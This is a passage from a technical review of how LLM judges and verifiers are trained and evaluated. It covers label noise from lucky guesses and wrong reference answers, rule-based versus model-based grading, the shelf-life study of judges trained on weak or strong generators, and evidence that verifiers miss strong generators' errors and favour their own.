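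With four options, the same generator would guess right on 10 per cent of all questions, and one in seven of its "correct" responses would be a guess. With ten options, the share would be about 6 per cent. The share is higher for a weaker generator. If it knows only 20 per cent of the yes-or-no answers, two-thirds of its "correct" responses are guesses.

The problem is worse when all the pairs come from a single generator. In this simplified example, the generator either always answers a question correctly or guesses. Questions it always answers correctly produce no incorrect responses and so no pairs. Every pair therefore comes from a question on which it guesses, and the better response is a lucky guess. A second generator can help if it reliably answers some of those questions, because its soundly argued responses can be paired with the first generator's wrong guesses. For yes-or-no questions,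 this is a reason to mix generators apart from variety of style. But the judge might then learn to recognise the generator instead.

These labels do not harm a reference-based verifier. CompassVerifier's grading prompt, like FARE's, instructs the judge to ignore errors in the reasoning. But using such a verifier to label data for a reference-free one does cause harm. Neither the xVerify nor the CompassVerifier paper measures how often a correct final answer follows from wrong reasoning.

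### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedy for wrongly rejected answers is to grade with rules first and have a language model recheck only the responses the rules reject. *TinyV* does this with a small model, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends the same approach where rules alone miss too many correct answers.

The second grader also makes errors. Of the 500 MATH responses mentioned above, a language model wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. One of the responses it accepted misstated the problem and left the answer box empty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such results, finds that model-based graders generally lean towards accepting. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2 per cent of incorrect responses but rejected 39 per cent of correct ones.

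Suppose the second grader accepts 80 per cent of the correct responses that the rules rejected, but also 5 per cent of the incorrect ones. The next table shows the effect on the earlier example.

| Pass rate | False "incorrect" labels: rules only | False "incorrect" labels: with second grader | False "correct" labels: rules only | False "correct" labels: with second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
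| 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 19.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.9 | 47.6% | 16.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The second grader greatly improves the strong generator's labels but makes the weak generator's "correct" labels much worse. A developer with a mixed pool should measure label noise separately for each generator, because an average would hide this difference.

Another option is to discard every response on which the two graders disagree. This keeps the lower of the two error rates in each row and, in the example, removes only 6 to 8 per cent of the responses. It suits data for reference-free verifiers and pairwise judges, which do not need training on unusual answer forms. Reference-based verifiers need that training, so CompassVerifier kept the disputed responses and discarded the easy ones.

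Grading with a model is fairly cheap. Using GPT-4o to grade xVerify's test set cost $13.09, or $20.15 with written reasoning, about 0.2 to 0.3 cents per response. At those prices, grading a million responses would cost roughly $2,100 to $3,300.

The improvement can be large when answers are hard to check. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning with different graders supplying the reward. The model reached 63.1 per cent on a 500-problem subset of MATH when Math-Verify was the grader and 82.2 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier. It reached 81.6 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B, which had no special training as a verifier, so most of the gain came from using a language model as the grader. The team had also removed problems with whole-number answers, which are the easiest for Math-Verify to grade.

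**Human audit.** People can check a sample instead of every label. To find wrongly rejected answers, it is most useful to sample the strongest generator's rejected responses, where labels are noisiest in the example above. A random sample of 400 would estimate the share of false labels to within about five percentage points. Finding faulty arguments behind correct answers takes longer because someone has to read the whole solution. A model could read it instead, as in ScalePRM, but may miss the more convincing errors of strong generators, which a later section covers.

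Audits can also uncover wrong reference answers. If 2 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, a generator with a pass rate of 0.9 will write 18 correct responses per 1,000 that even a perfect grader would mark incorrect. The same 1,000 responses would contain about 100 real errors, so about 15 per cent of the "incorrect" labels would be false. CompassVerifier's grading prompt does not allow for wrong reference answers, since it instructs the judge never to question them.

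A developer can replace yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with ones that require a number, which a generator will rarely guess. Math-Verify also does best on numerical answers. Algebraic expressions are just as hard to guess but harder to grade. Requiring numbers narrows the set of seed questions, because many questions in law or medicine have no numerical answer. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question often leaves one with a text answer. This reduces lucky guesses, but the grader will wrongly reject more answers unless it is a capable language model.

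### Labels from repeated votes

When there is no known answer, some developers have a judge vote many times and use the majority verdict as the label. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) did this for two tasks, helpful conversation and summarisation. A single 8-billion-parameter generator wrote two responses to each prompt, and Qwen-3-32B compared them 32 times in random order.

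On average, 91.9 per cent of votes matched the majority for conversation and 88.1 per cent for summaries. The team calls this self-consistency and warns that a high value does not mean the judge agrees with people. A judge that always preferred the longer response would be perfectly self-consistent. Extra votes reduce random variation, but they would not correct that preference.

Banerjee and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b, the judge they used to evaluate the finished models, with human judges. Two of the researchers each judged the same 50 comparisons per task. They agreed with gpt-oss-20b 72 and 76 per cent of the time on conversation, and 78 and 66 per cent on summaries. That is about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 80 per cent of the time on conversation and 60 per cent on summaries. The check did not cover Qwen-3-32B, which made the training labels.

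The votes made up about 99 per cent of the cost of the synthetic data. Each pair still cost only 1 cent for conversation and 2 cents for summaries, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human label. The team used the pairs to train models that write responses, and a few hundred dollars' worth produced most of the improvement. Spending more helped little and sometimes made the models worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that new pairs added less and less information because a single generator wrote them all and a single judge labelled them, but they did not test a second generator or judge.

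## Judges trained on weak generators and tested on strong ones

Banerjee and colleagues did not test the effect of other generators. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh and colleagues trained some judges on responses from weak, mostly older models and others on responses from strong, mostly newer ones, then tested every judge on both kinds of responses. The judges trained on the strong models' responses provide a control that the 2024 transfer test with PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked.

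### Nine generators in two groups

Singh and colleagues took questions from the olympiad-style collection DeepScaleR and from MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Nine open models each wrote 20 responses to every question. In the table, "questions kept" is the share of questions for which a generator's 20 responses include at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Generator | Released | Group | Pass rate, DeepScaleR | Pass rate, MMLU-Pro | Questions kept, DeepScaleR | Questions kept, MMLU-Pro |
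|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | weak | 0.17 | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | weak | 0.23 | 0.43 | 52% | 76% |
| Qwen2 7B | June 2024 | weak | 0.24 | 0.41 | 52% | 79% |
| Ministral-8B | October 2024 | weak | 0.26 | 0.35 | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | strong | 0.42 | 0.56 | 64% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | January 2025 | strong | 0.42 | 0.65 | 65% | 51% |
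| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | strong | 0.49 | 0.69 | 63% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | strong | 0.49 | 0.58 | 57% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | strong | 0.50 | 0.69 | 47% | 34% |

No generator has a pass rate between 0.26 and 0.42 on DeepScaleR, or between 0.43 and 0.56 on MMLU-Pro, so any cutoff within those ranges would produce the same grouping.

The strong generators are mostly newer than the weak ones, although Ministral-8B came out a month after the two Qwen2.5 models. They are also generally larger, with 7 to 70 billion parameters compared with 7 to 9 billion. If a judge struggles with strong responses, the study therefore cannot show whether skill, age or size is responsible. Both groups come from the same four developers, so a generator from an unfamiliar developer might bring a bigger change in style than any tested.

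A generator's average pass rate does not show how many questions are kept. Llama-3.3-70B was right in half of its attempts on DeepScaleR, but only 47 per cent of the problems had both correct and incorrect attempts. The questions dropped were mostly hard ones for weak generators and mostly easy ones for strong generators.

Singh and colleagues used only questions that remained in both the weak and the strong data, so that different questions could not explain a difference in results. This control is sensible, but it removes the hard problems that only strong generators solve, for which older generators can't supply any pairs. Outside the experiment, a developer who adds a strong generator might therefore gain more than these results suggest.

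### Templates, temperatures and training

Each generator produced one response at temperature 0, four at 0.4, and five each at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with no top-p limit. For DeepScaleR, the team chose one of four prompt templates at random for each response. Three specify how to present the final answer, and one of those also requires steps with headings for complex problems. The fourth contains only the problem. For MMLU-Pro, the team used a single template.

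The settings resemble FARE's, but here the templates and the number of responses at each temperature are public. These details show that the two responses in a pair can follow different templates, even though both come from the same generator. If the grader misses more answers when the template doesn't prescribe a format, a judge could learn to prefer a formal last line. The team does not report pass rates by template.

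The judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small 24B. No judge trained on responses from its own starting model, because earlier work had found that models favour their own responses and have trouble judging them. This left three generators for each training set:

| Starting model of the judge | Weak training set | Strong training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small 24B | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama-3.3-70B |
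| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral-Small 24B |

Every DeepScaleR training set had 70,000 examples, and every MMLU-Pro set had 10,000. GPT-4o wrote several critiques with verdicts for each pair, and the team kept a pair only if at least one verdict was right and at least one was wrong. They then trained judges in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the judge to reproduce a critique that reaches the right verdict.
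- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, which V-STaR applied to solutions, here favours critiques with the right verdict over those with the wrong one.
- **SFT and DPO together** gives the two objectives equal weight.

### Four measures from four accuracies

Each test set has 2,500 pairs, and the scores are consistent accuracies. The main tests use questions that were not in the training data.

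In the paper's notation, Acc_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy on strong responses of a judge trained on weak ones. Here are the four accuracies for Mistral-Small, trained with DPO on DeepScaleR:

| | Tested on weak responses | Tested on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak responses | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| Trained on strong responses | 66.30 | 69.73 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures as differences between these accuracies.

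- **FutureProof** = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20. The judge trained on weak responses does 3.2 points worse on strong ones.
- **RefreshAdvantage** = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) = 69.73 − 65.36 = 4.37. On strong responses, training on strong data adds 4.4 points.
- **BackCompatibility** = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26. On weak responses, the same change of training data costs 2.3 points.
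- **CompatibilityShift** = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) = 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43. The judge trained on strong responses does 3.4 points worse on weak ones.

RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility compare two judges on the same test pairs. FutureProof and CompatibilityShift compare one judge's results on two different test sets, so they also depend on which set is harder.

### Results on olympiad problems

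The table gives all four measures for the nine combinations of judge and training method on DeepScaleR.

| Judge | Method | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
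| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Average | | −3.6 | 4.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

With 2,500 pairs, sampling error alone is about two points either way for an accuracy near 50 per cent, so a single difference of one or two points means little. But the direction of the differences is consistent across judges. Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, and every judge did better on strong responses after training on strong data.

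That benefit depends on the training method, ranging from 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and from 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO, alone or combined with SFT. The method also affected accuracy much more than the generators did. When Mistral-Small trained on strong responses and judged strong responses, it scored 47.7 with SFT, 69.7 with DPO and 71.1 with both.

The paper also concludes that larger judges benefit more from new data under DPO, and attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-Small with DPO. The accuracies in its appendix show that Ministral-8B made this gain with both methods. With DPO alone, Mistral-Small gained 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral-8B and less than Llama-3.1-8B, so the DeepScaleR results do not support the conclusion.

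Training on strong responses lowered accuracy on weak ones by only 1.1 points on average. The judges trained with SFT always lost some accuracy, while two of the three trained with DPO alone gained slightly.

### Are the strong responses simply harder to judge?

The three starting models also did worse on strong responses before any training as judges, according to the appendix. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.8 on weak responses and 27.8 on strong ones, Ministral-8B 33.8 and 29.1, and Mistral-Small 40.8 and 38.0. The average gap is 3.5 points, almost the same as the average FutureProof drop of 3.6.

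A negative FutureProof value is therefore not good evidence that a judge has become too specialised in weak generators, because the strong test may be harder for all judges. The comparison is rough because two of the untrained models score not far above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, which leaves less room for a gap.

Strong generators may make more convincing mistakes, which the next section covers. Label noise could also contribute. With the grader from the previous section's example, about 3 per cent of the "incorrect" labels would be false at a pass rate of 0.22, and about 8 per cent at 0.45. Even a perfect judge would lose accuracy on the affected pairs.

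RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem because both judges are tested on the same pairs. CompatibilityShift is informative because it shows that training on strong responses changed which pairs the judges were good at. The untrained models did worse on strong pairs than on weak ones, but after this training, eight of the nine judges did better on strong pairs.

This baseline also weakens Singh and colleagues' argument that moving from weak to strong responses is harder for a judge than the reverse. They base it on the FutureProof drops being larger than the CompatibilityShift drops, but a harder strong test makes the FutureProof drops larger and the CompatibilityShift drops smaller even if the two moves are equally difficult.

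The strong training and test responses came from the same three generators: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama-3.3-70B. A judge trained on strong data might therefore do better on these generators without being any better at judging strong generators in general. The team could have checked this by testing the judges on responses from Qwen2.5 32B, which had already answered every question but was not in any training set. If most of the benefit is specific to the generators in the training data, a judge would need new training data for every important new generator.

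### Smaller effects on multiple-choice questions

The MMLU-Pro experiments used only Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small. FutureProof averaged −0.9, RefreshAdvantage 2.7, BackCompatibility 0.7 and CompatibilityShift −1.0. The signs mostly match those on DeepScaleR, except that judges trained on strong responses were here also slightly better on weak responses. With every method, Mistral-Small gained about one point more from strong data than Ministral-8B did.

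Singh and colleagues suggest that the effects are smaller on MMLU-Pro because it depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning. Other possible reasons are that the judges had one-seventh as many training examples, that all the responses followed one template, and that the judges learned less. The best score on unseen questions was 57.3 on MMLU-Pro and 71.4 on DeepScaleR. A judge that has learned little from any generator may show little difference between generators.

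### Continual training

Training a new judge from scratch is expensive, so developers may prefer to update an old one. Singh and colleagues tested this on DeepScaleR with DPO. They took each judge trained for three epochs on weak responses and trained it for one more epoch on strong responses. The table compares these continually trained judges with the two original kinds on unseen questions.

| Judge | Test responses | Trained on weak | Trained on strong | Weak, then strong |
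|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | weak | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong | 33.9 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Ministral-8B | weak | 56.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |
| Ministral-8B | strong | 54.9 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | weak | 68.6 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | strong | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.1 |

The paper describes continual training as a more balanced adaptation to old and new responses. A continually trained judge's scores on weak and strong responses are closer together than those of a judge trained only on weak ones, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Ministral-8B's scores moved closer together because it lost 1.1 points on weak responses and gained nothing on strong ones.

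All three judges trained from scratch on strong responses are about four points more accurate on those responses than their continually trained counterparts. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' conclusion that, after continual training, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small would gain little on strong responses from retraining from scratch.

The mistake seems to come from the plotted RefreshAdvantage values, which are about 0 for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-Small. These values match the continually trained judge's improvement over the judge trained on weak responses, not the remaining advantage of the judge trained from scratch. A value near zero therefore means continual training barely helped, not that it captured the full benefit.

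A longer update might have worked better. The continually trained judges had about 1,000 training steps on strong responses, while the judges trained from scratch had 2,800. The team also used a β of 1.0 instead of the usual 0.1. This DPO constant controls how strongly training keeps the judge close to its starting point. With 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B improved further on strong responses, to 38.4, but Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small fell to 53.1 and 62.4, below their scores before the update, even though the new training data came from the same generators as those responses.

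The update improved Mistral-Small by 3.3 points on strong responses to questions in its training data, but by only 0.7 on unseen questions. Much of what it learned may have been specific to the training questions.

### The cost of unseen questions

Singh and colleagues measured this effect with two more test sets for each judge. One pairs questions from the training data with new responses, and the other has questions the judge has not seen. Their measure, QuestionGen, is the accuracy on unseen questions minus the accuracy on seen ones, with the same generators in training and testing.

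On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 combinations of judge, training method and data did worse on unseen questions than on seen ones. The average loss was 4.9 points. The largest was 10.2 points, for Mistral-Small trained on strong responses with both methods, which scored 81.3 on seen questions and 71.1 on unseen ones. The exception was Ministral-8B trained on strong responses with SFT, which did 0.6 points better on unseen questions. On MMLU-Pro, all 12 combinations did worse on unseen questions, by 2.8 points on average.

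The unseen questions were not noticeably harder. On DeepScaleR, the untrained models averaged only 0.3 points lower on them. The loss must therefore come mostly from training.

One likely cause is that the judges memorised the final answers to their training questions, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected of their verifiers. This would also fit the larger losses of Mistral-Small, which has more capacity to memorise. The study does not test this directly.

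The paper recommends exposing judges to the questions they are likely to evaluate. This can help when the set of questions is fixed, such as a benchmark or the training questions for another model. But if the developer knows the answers to those questions, a reference-based verifier is usually simpler. Users will keep asking new questions, so the score on unseen questions better predicts how a judge will perform in general use.

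In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues found a similar weakness in existing fine-tuned judges. They did well on tests that resembled their training data, sometimes better than GPT-4, but generalised less well than GPT-4. The results on DeepScaleR and MMLU-Pro also show that a judge can lose accuracy even when only the questions are new and the subject, difficulty and generators stay the same.

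In practice, new questions and new generators arrive together. Mistral-Small, trained on weak responses with both methods, scored 76.9 on weak responses to seen questions and 65.2 on strong responses to unseen ones. A developer who tested it only on new weak responses to the training questions would overestimate its accuracy by almost 12 points.

### Consequences for choosing generators

If a developer has to choose one group, these results favour strong generators. On average, training on strong responses added 4.1 points on strong DeepScaleR responses and cost 1.1 on weak ones. If a share *s* of the responses to be judged comes from strong generators, strong training data is better when

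4.1*s* > 1.1(1 − *s*),

which holds when *s* is above about 21 per cent. The threshold varies widely between judges. For Ministral-8B with SFT it is 62 per cent, because that judge gained only 2.0 points on strong responses and lost 3.3 on weak ones.

The choice of generator also depends on the seed questions. Even with 20 responses per question, Llama-3.3-70B could supply pairs for only 34 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, while Qwen2 7B could do so for 79 per cent.

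#### No test of a mixed pool

Xu and colleagues cite this study when they describe FARE's mix of generators, but the study does not test whether such a mix helps. Every training set combines three generators, either all weak or all strong. The continually trained judges learned from six generators, but only three at a time, so their results do not show the effect of mixing them.

The study supports including recent, strong generators. FARE's pool contains all five strong generators from the study and two of the four weak ones. Adding weak generators might recover some of the 1.1 points that judges lost on weak responses when trained only on strong ones. But with a fixed number of training examples, each weak pair replaces a strong one.

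Suppose a judge trained on an equal mix scored halfway between the two existing judges on each test. Compared with a judge trained only on strong responses, it would gain about 0.5 points on weak responses and lose about 2 on strong ones. A mix would be the better choice for a general-purpose judge only if the first 35,000 examples from each group brought well over half the benefit of 70,000. This is plausible, because each additional example usually helps less, but the study does not test it. Its existing data would be enough to do so, by training a judge on 35,000 examples from each of the same training sets and scoring it on the same test sets.

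#### Newer generators and replacement judges

The newest generator in the study was released in March 2025. All nine generators are ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the results do not cover reasoning models such as QwQ. Reasoning models' long responses might be harder to grade for a judge trained on short solutions, or the extra working might make errors easier to find.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied the related problem of what happens to scores when developers replace the judge. They kept the responses fixed and compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model, on four datasets. They warn that a score can change even when the responses have not. Their experiments concern upgrades to the judge itself, not the generators behind its training data, so they do not replicate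 the shelf-life study.

The warning still applies to a judge retrained on newer responses. BackCompatibility compares only average accuracy, and two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs. A developer who replaces a judge should therefore have the new one reassess the older models' responses before comparing the scores of older and newer models.

Singh and colleagues found no consistent pattern in FutureProof across judges or training methods, and recommend measuring it separately for each judge. Measuring it for a new generator requires questions with known answers that the judge has not seen, and enough responses from the generator to form pairs. Running the judge's untrained starting model on the same pairs is also useful. If performance drops by about the same amount for both models, the new responses may be harder to judge, and retraining may not close the gap.

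## Fifteen generators and fifteen verifiers: whose errors are hardest to detect

Singh and colleagues' untrained models were less accurate on strong generators' responses, which suggests that those responses are harder to judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale. Each of their 15 models solved problems as a generator and checked every model's solutions as a verifier. They did not train any of the models as judges.

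Fourteen of the models are open ones from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifteenth is GPT-4o. The problems cover three areas:

- 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level;
- 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro;
- 901 language-reasoning problems from ReClor, FOLIO and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

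Each generator wrote 64 solutions to every problem, by default at temperature 0.7. For mathematics, the team graded the solutions with Math-Verify, then used other matching programs and two language models to recheck those it rejected. From each set of 64, they drew eight for the verifiers to judge, four correct and four incorrect where possible. If only two of the 64 were correct, they drew both and six incorrect ones. The 15 verifiers judged 533,280 sampled solutions, giving about 8 million verdicts.

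The verifier received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and wrote an explanation followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect. Zhou and colleagues report the true positive rate, the true negative rate (the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier rejects) and their average, called balanced accuracy. A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Weak generators fail on easy problems, while strong ones fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the generator with the difficulty of the problem. To measure true negative rates, the team kept only problems on which each of the 15 generators had made at least one error, and drew one incorrect solution per generator for each problem. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They measured true positive rates in the same way, with correct solutions.

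### Strong generators' errors are harder to detect

Most true positive rates were above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators. True negative rates fell sharply as generators improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's incorrect solutions but only 17 per cent of Qwen3-32B's. The trend was the same in all three areas and for nearly every verifier.

These rates determine how useful a verifier is as a filter. If a generator's pass rate is *p*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

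*p* × TPR / [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR)],

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Suppose the pass rate is 0.5 and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions. With a true negative rate of 0.68, filtering raises the share of correct solutions from 50 to 74 per cent. With a rate of 0.17, it raises the share only to 52 per cent.

Filtering can bring a weaker generator close to a stronger one in accuracy. On 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70 to 80 per cent of the time on average, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o removed the solutions it classified as incorrect, the difference was 2.5 points.

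The fall from 68 to 17 per cent probably overstates the effect of strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and verifiers tend to be more lenient towards models like themselves. Some of the Qwen3-32B solutions marked incorrect may also have been mislabelled, despite the extra graders.

The trend also appeared with two reasoning versions of Qwen3 as verifiers, although their true negative rates seem to have fallen less. It appeared again with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and with two other verification prompts, one of which instructed the verifier to solve the problem first.

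### Contradictions and missing cases

One problem in the study shows how a strong generator's error can go undetected. Two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime. The answer is (1 + 25)/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including those it had described as giving an odd sum, and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2, made no other mistake, and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution. Although it could evidently solve the problem, this time it followed GPT-4o's argument instead of checking the list of cases.

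To find out how common such differences are, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 incorrect solutions for surface-level errors. They counted self-contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or elementary facts, and missing final answers. Such errors became rarer as generators became stronger, which fits the fall in true negative rates. But GPT-4.1-mini, like the verifiers, may overlook more errors in strong generators' solutions, so the real decline could be smaller than the measured one.

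*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by deliberately introducing errors into chains of reasoning about images. It then prompted six models to find the flaw. The models detected 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions but only 30 to 68 per cent of omissions, where a premise was missing. Llama-3.1-8B's mistake in the prime-number problem was a contradiction, and GPT-4o's missing case resembles an omission.

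Errors designed to fool a verifier can be easier to detect than other errors. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can detect false citations, three language models caught 92 to 100 per cent of the adversarial entries but only 66 to 73 per cent of the 90 entries that GPT-5.1 generated. A developer who inserts errors by rule, as FARE's developers did for tool calls, may therefore leave out some of the hardest to detect.

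### The difficulty of the problem and the ability of the verifier

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 generators on it, and divided the problems into four equal-sized groups. Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems. Their true negative rates showed no consistent trend with difficulty, except that the two reasoning models also detected more errors on easier problems.

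Verifiers may reject correct solutions to hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks one of the two same-coloured balls among the six now in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected it.

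On multiple-choice questions, this approach can be worse than guessing. Suppose a verifier always gets a three-option question wrong and accepts only solutions that agree with its own answer. It rejects every correct solution and about half of the incorrect ones, since those have one of two wrong answers. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 0.5, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25. With ten options, it would reject eight-ninths of the incorrect solutions, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.44. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 0.5 on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

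Models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers, but the relationship depends on difficulty. It was strongest for problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40 to 50 per cent of the time. On these problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own pass rate. On hard mathematics problems, with average pass rates of 10 to 30 per cent, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1.

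### Verifiers accept errors from similar models

How often a generator's errors escape detection depends on its similarity to the verifier as well as its strength. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models and measured how similar two models were by the average similarity between embeddings of their solutions to the same problems. The more similar the solutions, the more of the generator's incorrect answers the verifier accepted. Verification helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked its own work.

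*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect of judging one's own errors. Six models each judged incorrect answers to questions about medical images. The answers came from all six models, and the verifiers were not told which model had written each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each generator's errors passed. All six models accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepts 30 per cent of comparable errors from others would accept between 50 and 79 per cent of its own.

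Using several verifiers may help less than expected, because they tend to miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much independent information as two.

### Newer generators and verifiers

The models in the 15-by-15 study are well behind those of late 2026. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer generators (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). The problems came from recent mathematics olympiads and similar competitions, and most were open-ended. Human experts spent more than 500 hours checking all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions.

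Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest to detect, which agrees with the earlier study. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to detect, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions. Gemini could have missed its own errors because it was lenient towards its own work, but that would not explain why GPT-5 also detected fewer of Gemini's errors than of its own. A generator's pass rate is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how hard its errors are to detect.

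Pandit and colleagues also tested 29 judge models on these solutions. For each one they report the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean of its true positive and true negative rates. The two means imply the following rates, in per cent:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 |

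The weaker verifiers accept almost everything. Even gpt-oss-20B, the starting model for FARE-20B, missed 43 per cent of the incorrect steps.

More reasoning helped on these problems, where it can reveal a faulty step. When gpt-oss-20B switched from low to high reasoning effort, its harmonic mean rose from 59.7 to 70.9, whereas a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts barely helped. But the benefit doesn't extend to every subject, because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), the large version of GPT 5.4 accepted 90 per cent of correct factual answers with more reasoning effort, up from 82 per cent, but it rejected only 61 per cent of incorrect ones, down from 64 per cent.

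Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying is easier than solving, because the three generators judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. That share is easy to match, because a model that writes 60 per cent of its steps correctly can judge 60 per cent of them correctly by accepting every one. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, however, reports that on several benchmarks language models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks.

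### Quantity against difficulty in training data

None of these studies trained a judge on the responses, so their implications for training data can only be inferred. One argument comes from the cross-entropy loss in the first section. For an incorrect response, the size of the training signal (the gradient with respect to the verifier's score before its conversion to a probability) equals *v*, the probability of correctness that the verifier assigns. The signal is therefore 18 times as strong for an incorrect response given a probability of 0.9 as for one given 0.05. This suggests that a judge should learn more from errors it accepts than from errors it already detects.

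Suppose a developer can sample 10,000 responses from either a weak generator with a pass rate of 0.25 or a strong one with a pass rate of 0.85. Suppose also that the judge's starting model detects 68 per cent of the weak generator's errors and 17 per cent of the strong one's. The pass rates are invented, but the detection rates are those of Qwen2.5-72B on errors by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B respectively.

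| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect responses | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Errors the starting model detects | 5,100 | 255 |
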